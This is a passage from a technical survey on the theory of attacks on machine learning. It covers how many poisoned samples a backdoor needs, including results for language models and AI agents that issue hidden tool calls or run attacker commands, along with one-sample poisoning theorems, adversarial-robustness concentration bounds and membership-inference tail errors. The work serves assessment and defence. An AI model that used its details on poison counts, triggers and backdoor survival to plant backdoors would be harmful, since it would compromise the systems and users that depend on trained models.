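An attacker can also multiply samples by a random factor. Multiplying 1% of centred samples by 10 roughly doubles the measured variance in every direction. A Gaussian surrogate would spread this increase over all samples, although 99% of the real ones are unchanged. *Heavy-Tailed Principal Component Analysis* (2026) notes that statisticians already use such random multipliers to model contaminated inputs. A defender can prevent this violation more easily than a trigger, by limiting the norm of inputs or rejecting pixel values outside the valid range.

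The theorems allow features to depend on each other within a sample but require the samples to be independent. Someone who submits hundreds of near-copies, or designs each sample after seeing the rest of the dataset, violates this requirement without making any single sample look unusual.

In Mai and Liao's model, non-Gaussian distributions in uninformative directions do not affect the limit, so an attacker should gain little by scattering small irregularities over many of these directions. To have an effect, an irregularity has to lie along a direction that the classifier uses, and an attacker can make the classifier use that direction by flipping labels.

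Even an attacker who can't alter the training data can exploit structure already in the data. At κ = 0.05 in the table, nearly all the failures under attack come from the half of the inputs clumped near the boundary. An attacker who recognises those inputs and perturbs only them succeeds 72% of the time, compared with the 18% that the Gaussian formula predicts for a typical input.

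## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

The backdoor theory described so far holds the poisoned share of the training set fixed as the dataset grows. At a share of 0.1%, an attacker needs 10 poisoned samples out of 10,000 but 1,000 out of a million. If an attack instead needs the same number of samples at any dataset size, larger datasets are easier to poison because they offer more places to insert those samples. Results from one dataset size can't distinguish the two descriptions, because the count then determines the share, but taking the limit requires choosing which one to hold fixed.

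### A theory with a fixed share

*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) studies ridge regression on independent standard Gaussian features. Half the labels are +1 and half are −1, independent of the features, so the trigger is the only thing to learn. The attacker poisons a share q of the dataset as in the earlier linear model, but the test trigger has the same strength α as the training trigger. In the proportional limit, the success rate is again Φ(mean/standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are those of a triggered input's score. Without poisoning, the success rate is 50%.

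The theory predicts that attack success rises linearly while q is small and then levels off. Granziol and Flynn compare this prediction with results from regression on MNIST, using a 2×2 square as the trigger, and from ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs. They report "strong qualitative agreement", meaning that success rises steeply and then plateaus.

Granziol and Flynn's CIFAR-10 results for a 110-layer network look more like a threshold than a linear increase. With a learning rate of 0.01, the attack succeeded 2.4% of the time at q = 0.1% and 71% of the time at q = 0.3%. With a learning rate of 0.03, it succeeded 77% of the time at q = 0.1%. The linear theory does not include the learning rate, and they say it does not extend to deep networks.

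All these comparisons vary q within one dataset, so they can't distinguish the effect of the share of poisoned samples from the effect of their number. A comparison between datasets hints that the number matters. As q falls, the trigger fades from the leading eigenvectors of the input Hessian (the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input), and this happens at shares about 30 times lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet is about 25 times larger, so the number of poisoned images is similar. But this result concerns how visible the trigger is inside the model, not how often the attack works.

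### The same formula with a fixed count

A short calculation for least squares shows what the choice does. Suppose that k of the n samples carry the trigger and the label +1. Along the trigger direction, ordinary variation gives the samples a total squared length of about n, and the triggers add α²k. The products of trigger component and label sum to about αk, because the ordinary variation is unrelated to the labels. The fitted coefficient is the ratio of the two, and a test trigger multiplies it by α:

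mean response to the trigger ≈ α²k / (n + α²k)

A response of 1 would reproduce the attacker's label exactly. The table shows three ways of letting n grow.

| Held fixed as n grows | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of 0.1%, α² = 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Count of 10, α² = 100 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Count of 10, α² = p = 0.1n | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two rows describe the same attack at n = 10,000, and that dataset doesn't determine which row applies at other values of n. In the third row, ten samples are enough at every n because the trigger's squared length grows with the number of features. That growth is reasonable for a patch that covers a fixed fraction of an image as the resolution increases. But if an assessor collects more images at the same resolution, p and α stay the same, and the second row applies.

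In the third row, the response also varies between training sets, and unlike in the usual proportional limit, this variation does not shrink as n grows. The trigger is as long as a typical input, so it amplifies the random error in the coefficient along the trigger. With p/n = 0.1, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so a response of 0.5 means a success rate of 93%. But the response has a standard deviation of about 0.17 between training sets, and for a training set one standard deviation below average, the success rate is about 84%. As a result, no deterministic equivalent can predict the success rate in this limit.

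For zero penalty, Granziol and Flynn give the mean as 2α²q/(1 + α²q), twice the value from this calculation. Their proof drops the contribution of the original labels because it assumes they are balanced, but every poisoned sample originally had the label −1. The limit for a strong trigger also supports the smaller value, since their mean tends to 2 although the labels that the model is fitting are at most 1. The factor of two does not affect how the response scales with k and n.

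Seddik and Seddik find the same combination, α²q, in their linear model. When their model can learn a quadratic trigger detector, success depends on α⁴q instead. If the dataset grows a hundredfold and the count stays the same, the linear attack needs a trigger 10 times as strong, while the attack on the detector needs one only 3.2 times as strong. They offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant counts that researchers have found in language models. It does make large datasets cheaper to attack than linear theory suggests. At a fixed trigger strength, though, success still falls with the share, so the mechanism does not produce a constant count. (Nor is a larger share always better for the attacker, since Flynn and colleagues find that it can reduce the alignment with a very strong trigger.)

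### Experiments on language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) directly tested how many poisoned samples an attack needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. With three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

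The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They generated continuations of 300 held-out prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised per-token perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the increase then exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model at its standard data size.

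The experiment shows only that the required count is between 100 and 250, so the count could have grown by up to 2.5 times undetected. But the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43, so the required count can't be a fixed share of the training data or grow much faster than the fourth root of the dataset size.

However, model size grew along with the data, and larger models may learn more from each poisoned document. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this could offset some of the dilution from clean data. For a single model size, the amount of data varied only fourfold, which is a much weaker test.

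Smaller experiments by Souly and colleagues help to separate the two effects. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same training batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behavior. If so, the number of poisoned samples matters because, when they are rare, each one usually falls in a different batch and so adds another poisoned update.

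The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many poisoned samples the attack needed. In a language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples across the same range of dataset sizes.

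In the formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, the required number of poisoned samples grows as log log n. The formula for Llama gives about 30 poisoned samples for 80% success at n = 1,000 and 34 at n = 100,000. They warn that many other formulas would also fit this range. The printed formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 32 to 37 samples where the experiments needed 50 to 90, perhaps because of rounding, so an assessor shouldn't rely on these formulas for exact counts.

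The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the training settings. With 1,000 samples in total, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold had a smaller effect.

### Why clean data might not dilute the poison

The least-squares formula suggests one explanation. The n in its denominator is there because clean samples vary along the trigger direction and so provide evidence that this direction has nothing to do with the label. If they vary with variance s², the response becomes

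α²k / (n·s² + α²k)

For a patch in the corner of a photograph, s² is well above zero, because every clean image has some brightness there. A phrase that never occurs in clean text is more like a direction with s² = 0. The response then doesn't depend on n, and a single poisoned sample is enough to produce a response of 1. With a ridge penalty λ added to the total squared error, the response is α²k/(λ + α²k), which depends on the number of poisoned samples k but still not on n.

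This result depends on the convention for the penalty. Granziol and Flynn average the squared error over the samples, which multiplies the effective penalty by n and makes the poisoned share matter again, even when s² is zero. A language model is not a linear regression, so the regression model is only a plausible account of the experiments. It does produce a constant count with a fixed trigger strength, which the quadratic detector does not.

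Suppose an assessor applies a policy that treats untrusted text as harmless if it makes up less than 0.1% of the training data. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that policy allows about 155,000 documents of the average length in the experiment, roughly 600 times the number that was enough for the attack.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned data. *SilentCall* (2026) shows that they can. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher. No run reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even though 750 made up as much as 49% of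 the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181, a far narrower range than the hundredfold one tested by Souly and colleagues.

A backdoor also has to survive any training that developers do after pretraining. In the Pythia experiments, continued training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, while training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia. A real defender, however, may not know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic later training.

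Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested poisoning followed by a full sequence of later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoning only this stage, and then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The backdoor makes the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command, which favors the attacker.

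| Trigger, with 0.1% of tokens poisoned | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text, such as a file path | 13% | 52% | 93% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

A backdoor can therefore survive clean later training, but the poisoned share here is hundreds of times larger than the share Souly and colleagues used at 13 billion parameters. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model still responded to the rare string, but on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single seed, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so the results are too noisy to rank.

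These experiments use one corpus size, so they can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the data. With the same data and poison, though, larger models were more vulnerable. If that also holds for the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues may have found flat results because more clean data weakened the attack while larger models strengthened it. In that case, 250 documents might not be enough to poison a small model trained on an unusually large dataset.

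### A theorem about one sample

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough for a backdoor attack. The earlier error bounds it discusses contain a factor of one over the poisoned share of the training set. With one poisoned sample in a dataset of size n, that factor is n, which makes the bounds useless. Other proofs covered one sample but assumed that the attacker knew the entire training set. In the new theorem for linear classifiers, the attacker knows only the training method and its penalty, n, a bound R on the length of clean inputs, and a bound B on the size of the classifier's output.

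The theorem holds at finite n. The classifier minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx)

where the sum runs over the training samples and C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty. The poisoned sample has length r, a random direction and the label +1. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to every clean sample, so with high probability all the cosines are below some small τ.

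At the minimum, w equals C times the sum of y·x over the samples with margins below 1. Suppose that the poisoned sample were one of these. Its own contribution to its score would be C·r², and the n clean samples could cancel at most C·n·τ·R·r of that. If

r² − n·τ·R·r > 1/C

then its score would exceed 1, which contradicts the assumption. The trained classifier must therefore give the poisoned sample a score of at least 1. Adding B times the same vector to a test input raises its score by at least B, which is enough to make any clean input positive.

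If an attack uses only one poisoned sample, that sample's length has to exceed about nτR. For a dataset like the CIFAR-10 example, with 9,600 images and 3,072 features, τ has to be about 0.09 for a 99% chance that all the cosines are small. The poisoned sample then has to be about 850 times as long as the longest clean input. With a million images, it has to be about 100,000 times as long. The poisoned share of the data falls to one in a million, but the trigger strength rises to compensate, as in the third row of the least-squares table.

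An image file with a fixed range of pixel values can't hold such a sample. If inputs have no fixed range, a defender who rejects anything longer than R would stop both the poisoned sample and any triggered input of that length. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their analysis.

The required length covers the worst case, in which every clean sample pulls against the poisoned one. In practice, many of these pulls cancel. Peinemann and colleagues report 100% attack success on image, text and tabular datasets with far shorter samples than the theorem requires and no visible loss of clean performance. The theorem therefore gives a sufficient length for an attack, and an assessor should not use it as the minimum.

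If the clean data have no component along the poisoned direction, τ is zero and the condition reduces to r > 1/√C. One poisoned sample of fixed length is then enough at every n, as long as C doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Peinemann and colleagues also show that in this case the poisoned linear model behaves exactly like the clean one on clean inputs, so no test on clean data could reveal the backdoor.

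The one-sample result extends to ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs. The network must be wide enough, and the attacker needs a bound on how quickly its output changes near the poisoned sample. The theorem is of little use for language models, because an attacker who can only publish text has no direct way to make a token's internal representation hundreds of times longer.

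## The claim that adversarial examples are inevitable

The results so far concern particular attacks and training methods. According to several much broader theorems from 2018 and 2019, for certain kinds of data, every classifier with a noticeable error rate has adversarial examples close to almost all inputs, however it was trained. If real images were data of this kind, no defence against evasion attacks could work.

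### The argument in three steps

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states the argument in terms of the error region E, the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

1. The classifier is imperfect, so E has some probability, such as 1%.
2. The data are concentrated, which means that every set with a probability of at least 1% lies within a short distance ε of almost all inputs.
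3. Almost every input therefore has an error within distance ε, and an attacker with budget ε can move the input there.

The third step follows from the definitions. Let E_ε be the set of all points within ε of E. The attacker succeeds on exactly the inputs in E_ε, so the error under attack is P(E_ε). The concentration function h(m, ε) is the smallest value of P(E_ε) over all sets E with probability at least m. A classifier with clean error m therefore has an error under attack of at least h(m, ε). This bound holds for any architecture and training method, and for a given m and ε its size depends only on how concentrated the data are.

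This definition, unlike the robust error in the adversarial-training results, counts an attack only if the classifier is wrong about the perturbed input itself, so a perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples.

Gilmer and colleagues proved the claim in 2018 for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody then extended it to any concentrated distribution.

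### Gaussian data

Independent Gaussian features with variance 1 are concentrated for Euclidean perturbations. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every set E:

P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε)

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. If E has probability 1%, Φ⁻¹(P(E)) is −2.33, so a perturbation of length 2.33 reaches E from at least half of all inputs, and one of length 4.65 reaches it from at least 99%. The half-space is the best case for the defender. If the same 1% is split between two opposite tails, a perturbation of length 2.33 reaches E from 81% of inputs.

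The inequality does not depend on the number of features p and is exact at every p. Dimension matters only when we compare the perturbation with the typical input length, √p. At p = 3,072 that length is about 55, so a perturbation of 2.33 is about 4% of it. With a single feature, the same perturbation is more than twice the typical length.

Making the classifier more accurate helps only slowly. Cutting the clean error from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the distance for half of all inputs from 2.33 to 4.75.

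### Why high dimension is not enough

The Gaussian example assumes independent features, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the inequality to correlated Gaussian features. For Euclidean attacks, the extended version replaces ε with ε/S, where S is the largest standard deviation of the data along any direction.

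Suppose all 3,072 features still have variance 1, but every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Then S is about 30. If a classifier's errors are the 1% of inputs furthest out along the direction of greatest variance, an attacker needs a perturbation of length about 71 to reach them from half of all inputs, which is longer than a typical input. S and the length of a typical input both grow in proportion to √p here, so adding more features of the same kind would not make the attack smaller relative to the input.

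The type of attack also matters. For independent Gaussian features and an ℓ∞ attack, Prescott and colleagues show that the original inequality holds with ε as the change allowed in each feature. The best error region for the defender depends on a single feature, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the others. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations, the lowest possible error under attack is 1.3% for a classifier with 1% clean error.

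In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues instead assumed that a generative model turns Gaussian noise into images. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, half the images it generates lie within 2.33L of any error region that contains 1% of them. That distance is short only if L is small, and the result applies to the generator's images, which may differ from real ones.

### Estimating concentration from a finite sample

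Mahloujifar and colleagues test whether real images are concentrated by searching for the error region that grows least when expanded. They fix a minimum probability and a perturbation budget ε, then look for a set that contains at least that share of the sampled images and whose ε-expansion contains as few of them as possible.

An unrestricted search would be useless because it could pick 1% of the sampled images and draw a tiny region around each one. If the images lie more than ε apart, the expanded set contains none of the others, and the data seem not to be concentrated at all. But the same set would contain almost no new images. The search therefore has to use shapes simple enough that their share of the sample is close to their true probability, both before and after expansion. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets defined by a neural network, the results on training and test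 images differed widely.

For ℓ∞ attacks, they cover the densest groups of images with T boxes and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. For ℓ2 attacks, the error region is a union of T balls. They prove that the best such set gives the true concentration as T and the number of samples n go to infinity, provided that n is at least T⁴. They note that T² samples can be enough, but with slower convergence. Their estimate for CIFAR-10 uses 40 boxes, for which T⁴ is about 2.6 million, while the dataset has 60,000 images. The theorem does not establish how accurate that estimate is.

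However, the two main errors both make P(E_ε) too high, so the method tends to overstate concentration. A restricted family may not contain the best set, and a heuristic search may miss the best set within the family. Sampling error can go either way, but it is small with thousands of test images. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that vulnerability is avoidable in principle, while a high one may just mean that the search failed.

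The table compares the estimates with models trained by Madry and colleagues (2018) for the ℓ∞ attacks and by Schott and colleagues (2019) for the ℓ2 attack. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and attack | Trained model: clean error | Trained model: error under attack | Best region found: clean error | Best region found: error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.35% | 8.3% |
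| MNIST, ℓ2 budget 1.5 | 1.0% | 20% | 1.08% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, was 89.3% for the ℓ∞ model on MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR-10. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. But on MNIST with the ℓ∞ attack, the trained model seemed close to the limit.

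### A better search with half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues search over half-spaces instead. Expanding a half-space only moves its boundary, by ε times the dual norm of its weights, so the expanded set is easy to compute. An attack reduces a linear classifier's margin by the same quantity. A good half-space needs a direction that has a small dual norm and along which the data vary a lot. The algorithm finds candidate directions with principal component analysis, raises their entries to various powers, and keeps the best one.

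They first test the half-space method on Gaussian data with 784 features, where the inequality gives the true answer. The results show that the box method can greatly overstate concentration. When the error region covers 50% of the distribution and the ℓ∞ budget is 1, the expanded region must cover at least 84.13%. The half-space method estimates this minimum at 84.18% and the box method at 100%. For a 5% error region, the true minimum is 25.95%, the half-space estimate is 26.4% and the box estimate is about 90%.

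The half-space method also needs less data. In the Gaussian test, about 1,000 samples bring the estimate within one percentage point of the truth. The proven bound on the number of samples needed for an error of δ is a constant times p·log p/δ², which would be about 50 million here if the constant were 1. As with ridge regression, the bound is far more pessimistic than the simulation.

On real images, the estimates fall sharply. For MNIST at a budget of 0.3, an error region of 1.25% expands to only 1.75%, compared with 7.2% for the box method at a similar clean error. The 2018 model therefore appeared close to the limit because the box method's search was weaker. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a region of 5.2% expands to 6.3%, compared with 18.1% for the box method.

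An expanded set can't be smaller than the original, so the true minimum for CIFAR-10 at a clean error of 5% must lie between 5% and roughly 6.3%. This range removes most of the doubt about how good the search is. At this budget, concentration forces at most about one additional error per hundred images.

### Where classifiers make their mistakes

These estimates allow the errors to be anywhere. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic. For two Gaussian classes, it proves that the error region that expands least is a half-space far out in one class, on the side away from the other. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, and no sensible training method would produce a classifier that gets only those inputs wrong.

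Classifiers with the same clean error can have different error under attack, depending on where their errors lie. In one example, the class centres are at distance 2 on either side of the true boundary, the variance is 1 in every direction, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. A classifier with 1% clean error then has 7% error under attack if its errors all lie in the far tail of one class, but 18% if they come from a slightly misplaced boundary.

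Zhang and Evans therefore require the error region to contain ambiguous images. They use CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share for any other label. An image officially labelled "bird" that 60% of people call a bird and 40% an airplane scores 0.8. The images that the most robust models misclassify have an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average over all test images is below 0.1. Zhang and Evans search for the region that expands least among regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17.

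For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 8% clean error, the estimated maximum robust accuracy is about 82%, compared with 90% without the label condition. The best trained model at the time reached 66%. Of its 34 points of error under attack, clean mistakes account for 8, concentration for about 2 and the label condition for about 8, which leaves about 16 unexplained.

Zhang and Evans describe such estimates as upper bounds on robustness, but their search is restricted and heuristic, so a better region might exist. The threshold of 0.17 comes from the errors of existing models, and a model that made different mistakes could escape the limit. The result is also sensitive to errors in the human labels, because Zhang and Evans's convergence theorem allows the threshold to shift by the average labelling error divided by the clean error. With a clean error of 0.05, a labelling error of 0.01 could shift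 the threshold by 0.2, which is more than its value.

The ambiguous images are also too few to account directly for most failures. Letting one robust model abstain on the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty raised its robust accuracy only from 59.5% to 60.4%. Even if the model had failed on all of those images, abstaining would have raised its robust accuracy only to 60.7%.

### Robust accuracy in current models

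The same CIFAR-10 test, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, is still a standard benchmark. The top-ranked model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%. That figure comes from AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks. RobustBench reports 73.10% for MeanSparse under stronger attacks.

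Robust accuracy has risen by about 27 points since Madry and colleagues' model. The images and the budget have not changed, so the concentration function is the same. Clean error fell by about 6 points over that period, which could account for roughly 7 of the 27 points, judging by the half-space estimates. The other 20 or so points reflect vulnerability that was avoidable, as the 2019 estimates suggested.

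For a clean error of 6.3%, the half-space results suggest a robustness limit of around 92%, about 19 points above the leading model. With the label condition, the gap is smaller but harder to estimate, because the estimated limit falls from about 91% at 5% clean error to 82% at 8%. Apart from sampling error, the true gap is at least as large as the measured one, because better attacks can only lower a model's measured robustness and better searches for error regions can only raise the estimated limit.

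### What survives of the argument

The inevitability theorem is valid and has no finite-size error, but whether its premise holds depends on the data distribution and the attack, and a large number of features does not guarantee it. The image benchmarks do not satisfy the premise at the attack budgets researchers usually test. Larger budgets, other attacks or other kinds of data would need separate estimates.

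None of this proves that anyone can train a classifier close to the limit. The classifier behind the half-space estimate is correct everywhere except on images that are extreme along one direction, and building it would require knowing every correct label in advance. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) survey 77 papers on how data affect robustness and treat concentration as one of several properties, with others such as the number of samples, the distance between classes and the share of wrong labels. They report that a robust model needs more samples than one that is merely accurate, which fits the leading model's use of synthetic images. They also caution that most formal results assume simple synthetic distributions.

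High dimension helps explain why random testing misses adversarial examples. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an input at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. An attacker can move the input straight towards the boundary, but a random perturbation is spread over all p dimensions, so its chance of crossing the boundary falls exponentially with p. This argument assumes that the input is already close to the boundary, so it does not show that every classifier must have adversarial examples.

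In experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the median network was 95.8% accurate, and a small chosen perturbation fooled it on about 90% of test images. Each of these images was then tested with 2,000 random perturbations of up to a given length. At least one fooled the network on 0.17% of the images when the limit was twice the length of the successful attack, and on 2.6% when it was five times that length.

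At up to ten times the length, the share rose to 41%, compared with the roughly 0.003% expected for a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions. The difference may arise because real boundaries curve towards the image, or because the attack didn't find the shortest route to the boundary. The theory is right that noise is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, but an assessor can't use the flat-boundary formula to calculate how many random trials would be enough.

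## Rare events: membership inference and privacy accounting

Most of the rates predicted so far were a few per cent or more, but auditors judge privacy attacks on much rarer events. A membership test is only useful if it seldom misidentifies a non-member as a member, so its false positive rate may have to be 0.1% or less. A limit that predicts averages well can be very inaccurate for rates this small.

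### How small errors grow in the tail

Suppose non-members have Gaussian scores, and a test classifies a record as a member when its score exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold using a predicted standard deviation. The table shows the false positive rates when the prediction is slightly too low.

| Intended false positive rate | Standard deviation 1% too low | Standard deviation 10% too low |
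| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.2% | 12.4% |
| 1% | 1.06% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.111% | 0.27% |
| 1 in a million | 1.26 in a million | 9.4 in a million |

A 1% error in the standard deviation changes the 10% rate by about 2% of its value and the one-in-a-million rate by 26%. When the threshold is z standard deviations from the mean, the relative error in a small rate is roughly z² times the relative error in the standard deviation. A 1% error would be small by the standards of the earlier sections. In the least-squares example with 20,000 samples, the standard deviation of one model's prediction errors varies by that much between training sets.

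A predicted rate can be wrong even when the mean and standard deviation are correct, because the score may be only approximately Gaussian. For a sum of k independent terms, each +1 or −1, the Berry-Esseen theorem limits the absolute difference between the true and Gaussian probabilities to at most 0.56/√k. With a million terms, this limit is 0.00056, so a predicted rate of 10% is accurate to within 0.06 percentage points. But if the predicted rate is one in a million, the bound only shows that the true rate is between zero and 561 in a million. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take about 300 billion terms.

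### Why auditors want few false positives

*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack that performs well on average may still be unsuitable for an audit if most of its accusations are false. Suppose an auditor tests a million records, of which 1,000 were in the training set. An attack that finds half the members at a false positive rate of 10% produces 500 correct accusations and 99,900 false ones. An attack that finds only 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.001% produces 50 correct accusations and about 10 false ones.

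Much of the theory instead measures attacks by their advantage, which is the true positive rate (the share of members found) minus the false positive rate. The first attack has an advantage of 40 percentage points and the second only 5.

Testing a very low false positive rate directly takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an auditor would need about three million non-members with no false positives. A formula is therefore attractive. Niu and colleagues calculate their thresholds without held-out data by assuming that the model's confidence in the true label is Gaussian after a logit transform. They also check this assumption and test what happens when it fails. These checks are sensible because errors grow quickly in the tail.

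### The limit for overparameterised least squares

*Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) derives the best possible membership test for least squares with more features than samples. The data have D independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and the model uses the first p of them. The true coefficient vector is random, with an expected squared length of 1, and the label noise has variance σ². The defender uses the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data exactly.

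The attacker knows the data distribution and the training method. It sees an input x and the model's prediction for x, but not the true label. The task would be trivial with the label, because the model reproduces every training label exactly.

Both members and non-members have predictions with mean zero, so the attacker has to rely on their variances. A member's prediction is its own noisy label, with variance

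V_in = σ² + ‖x‖²/D

For a non-member, the variance is

V_out = (n/p) · (1/D + (1 + σ² − p/D)/(p − n − 1)) · ‖x_p‖²

where x_p contains the p features that the model uses. This variance shrinks as p grows, because the training inputs span a smaller share of the p dimensions and a new input has less in common with them. In the proportional limit both predictions are Gaussian, and the best test compares their likelihoods. If V_in is the larger variance, the test calls x a member when the squared prediction exceeds

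V_in · V_out · log(V_in/V_out) / (V_in − V_out)

If V_in is smaller than V_out, it classifies x as a member when the squared prediction is below this value. When D is much larger than p, V_in/V_out tends to κ − 1, which gives the following results.

| κ | V_in/V_out | Advantage of the best test | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.14% |
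| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 17% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 48% | 27% |

The advantage falls to zero at κ = 2, where the variances match, and then rises towards 100%. The rows for κ = 1.5 and κ = 3 have the same advantage, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attacker finds 14 times as many members at κ = 3. Members have the more extreme predictions at κ = 3, so a prediction far from zero is strong evidence of membership. At κ = 1.5, their predictions lie closer to zero, where non-members' predictions are also common.

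### The same test at a finite sample size

Tan and colleagues also derive the distribution of predictions at finite n and p, and note that it has no closed form. It is still easy to describe. A member's prediction is exactly Gaussian at every n. A non-member's prediction is Gaussian once the training inputs are fixed, but its variance depends on those inputs. When D is much larger than p, that variance is

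(1 + σ²) · ‖x_p‖² · B / χ²(p − n + 1)

where B is the share of ‖x_p‖² that lies in the span of the training inputs. B has a beta distribution with parameters n/2 and (p − n)/2, and it is independent of the chi-squared variable. The average of this expression is exactly V_out, so the limit formula has the right variance at every n. But a mixture of Gaussians with different variances has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the average variance. Numerical integration at κ = 10 gives these false positive rates:

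| Rate predicted by the limit | Actual rate, n = 100 | Actual rate, n = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.123% | 0.106% |
| 1 in a million | 2.8 in a million | 1.4 in a million |

These rates are averages over training sets, but an auditor has only one trained model. That model's false positive rate depends on the squared length of its weights, which at n = 100 has a standard deviation across training sets of about 15% of its mean. When the nominal rate is one in a million, the actual rate is about 0.1 in a million if the squared length is one standard deviation below the mean, and nearly 5 in a million if it is one standard deviation above.

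The experiments that support the limit could not have detected this error. Tan and colleagues compare the predicted distributions with histograms of 20,000 predictions at n = 400, and the predicted advantage with a simulation at n = 100 that uses 100,000 predictions per distribution. They report very close agreement on the advantage, which is expected because the heavier tails change it by less than 0.1 percentage points at κ = 10. An event with a probability of one in a million will probably not occur in 100,000 draws.

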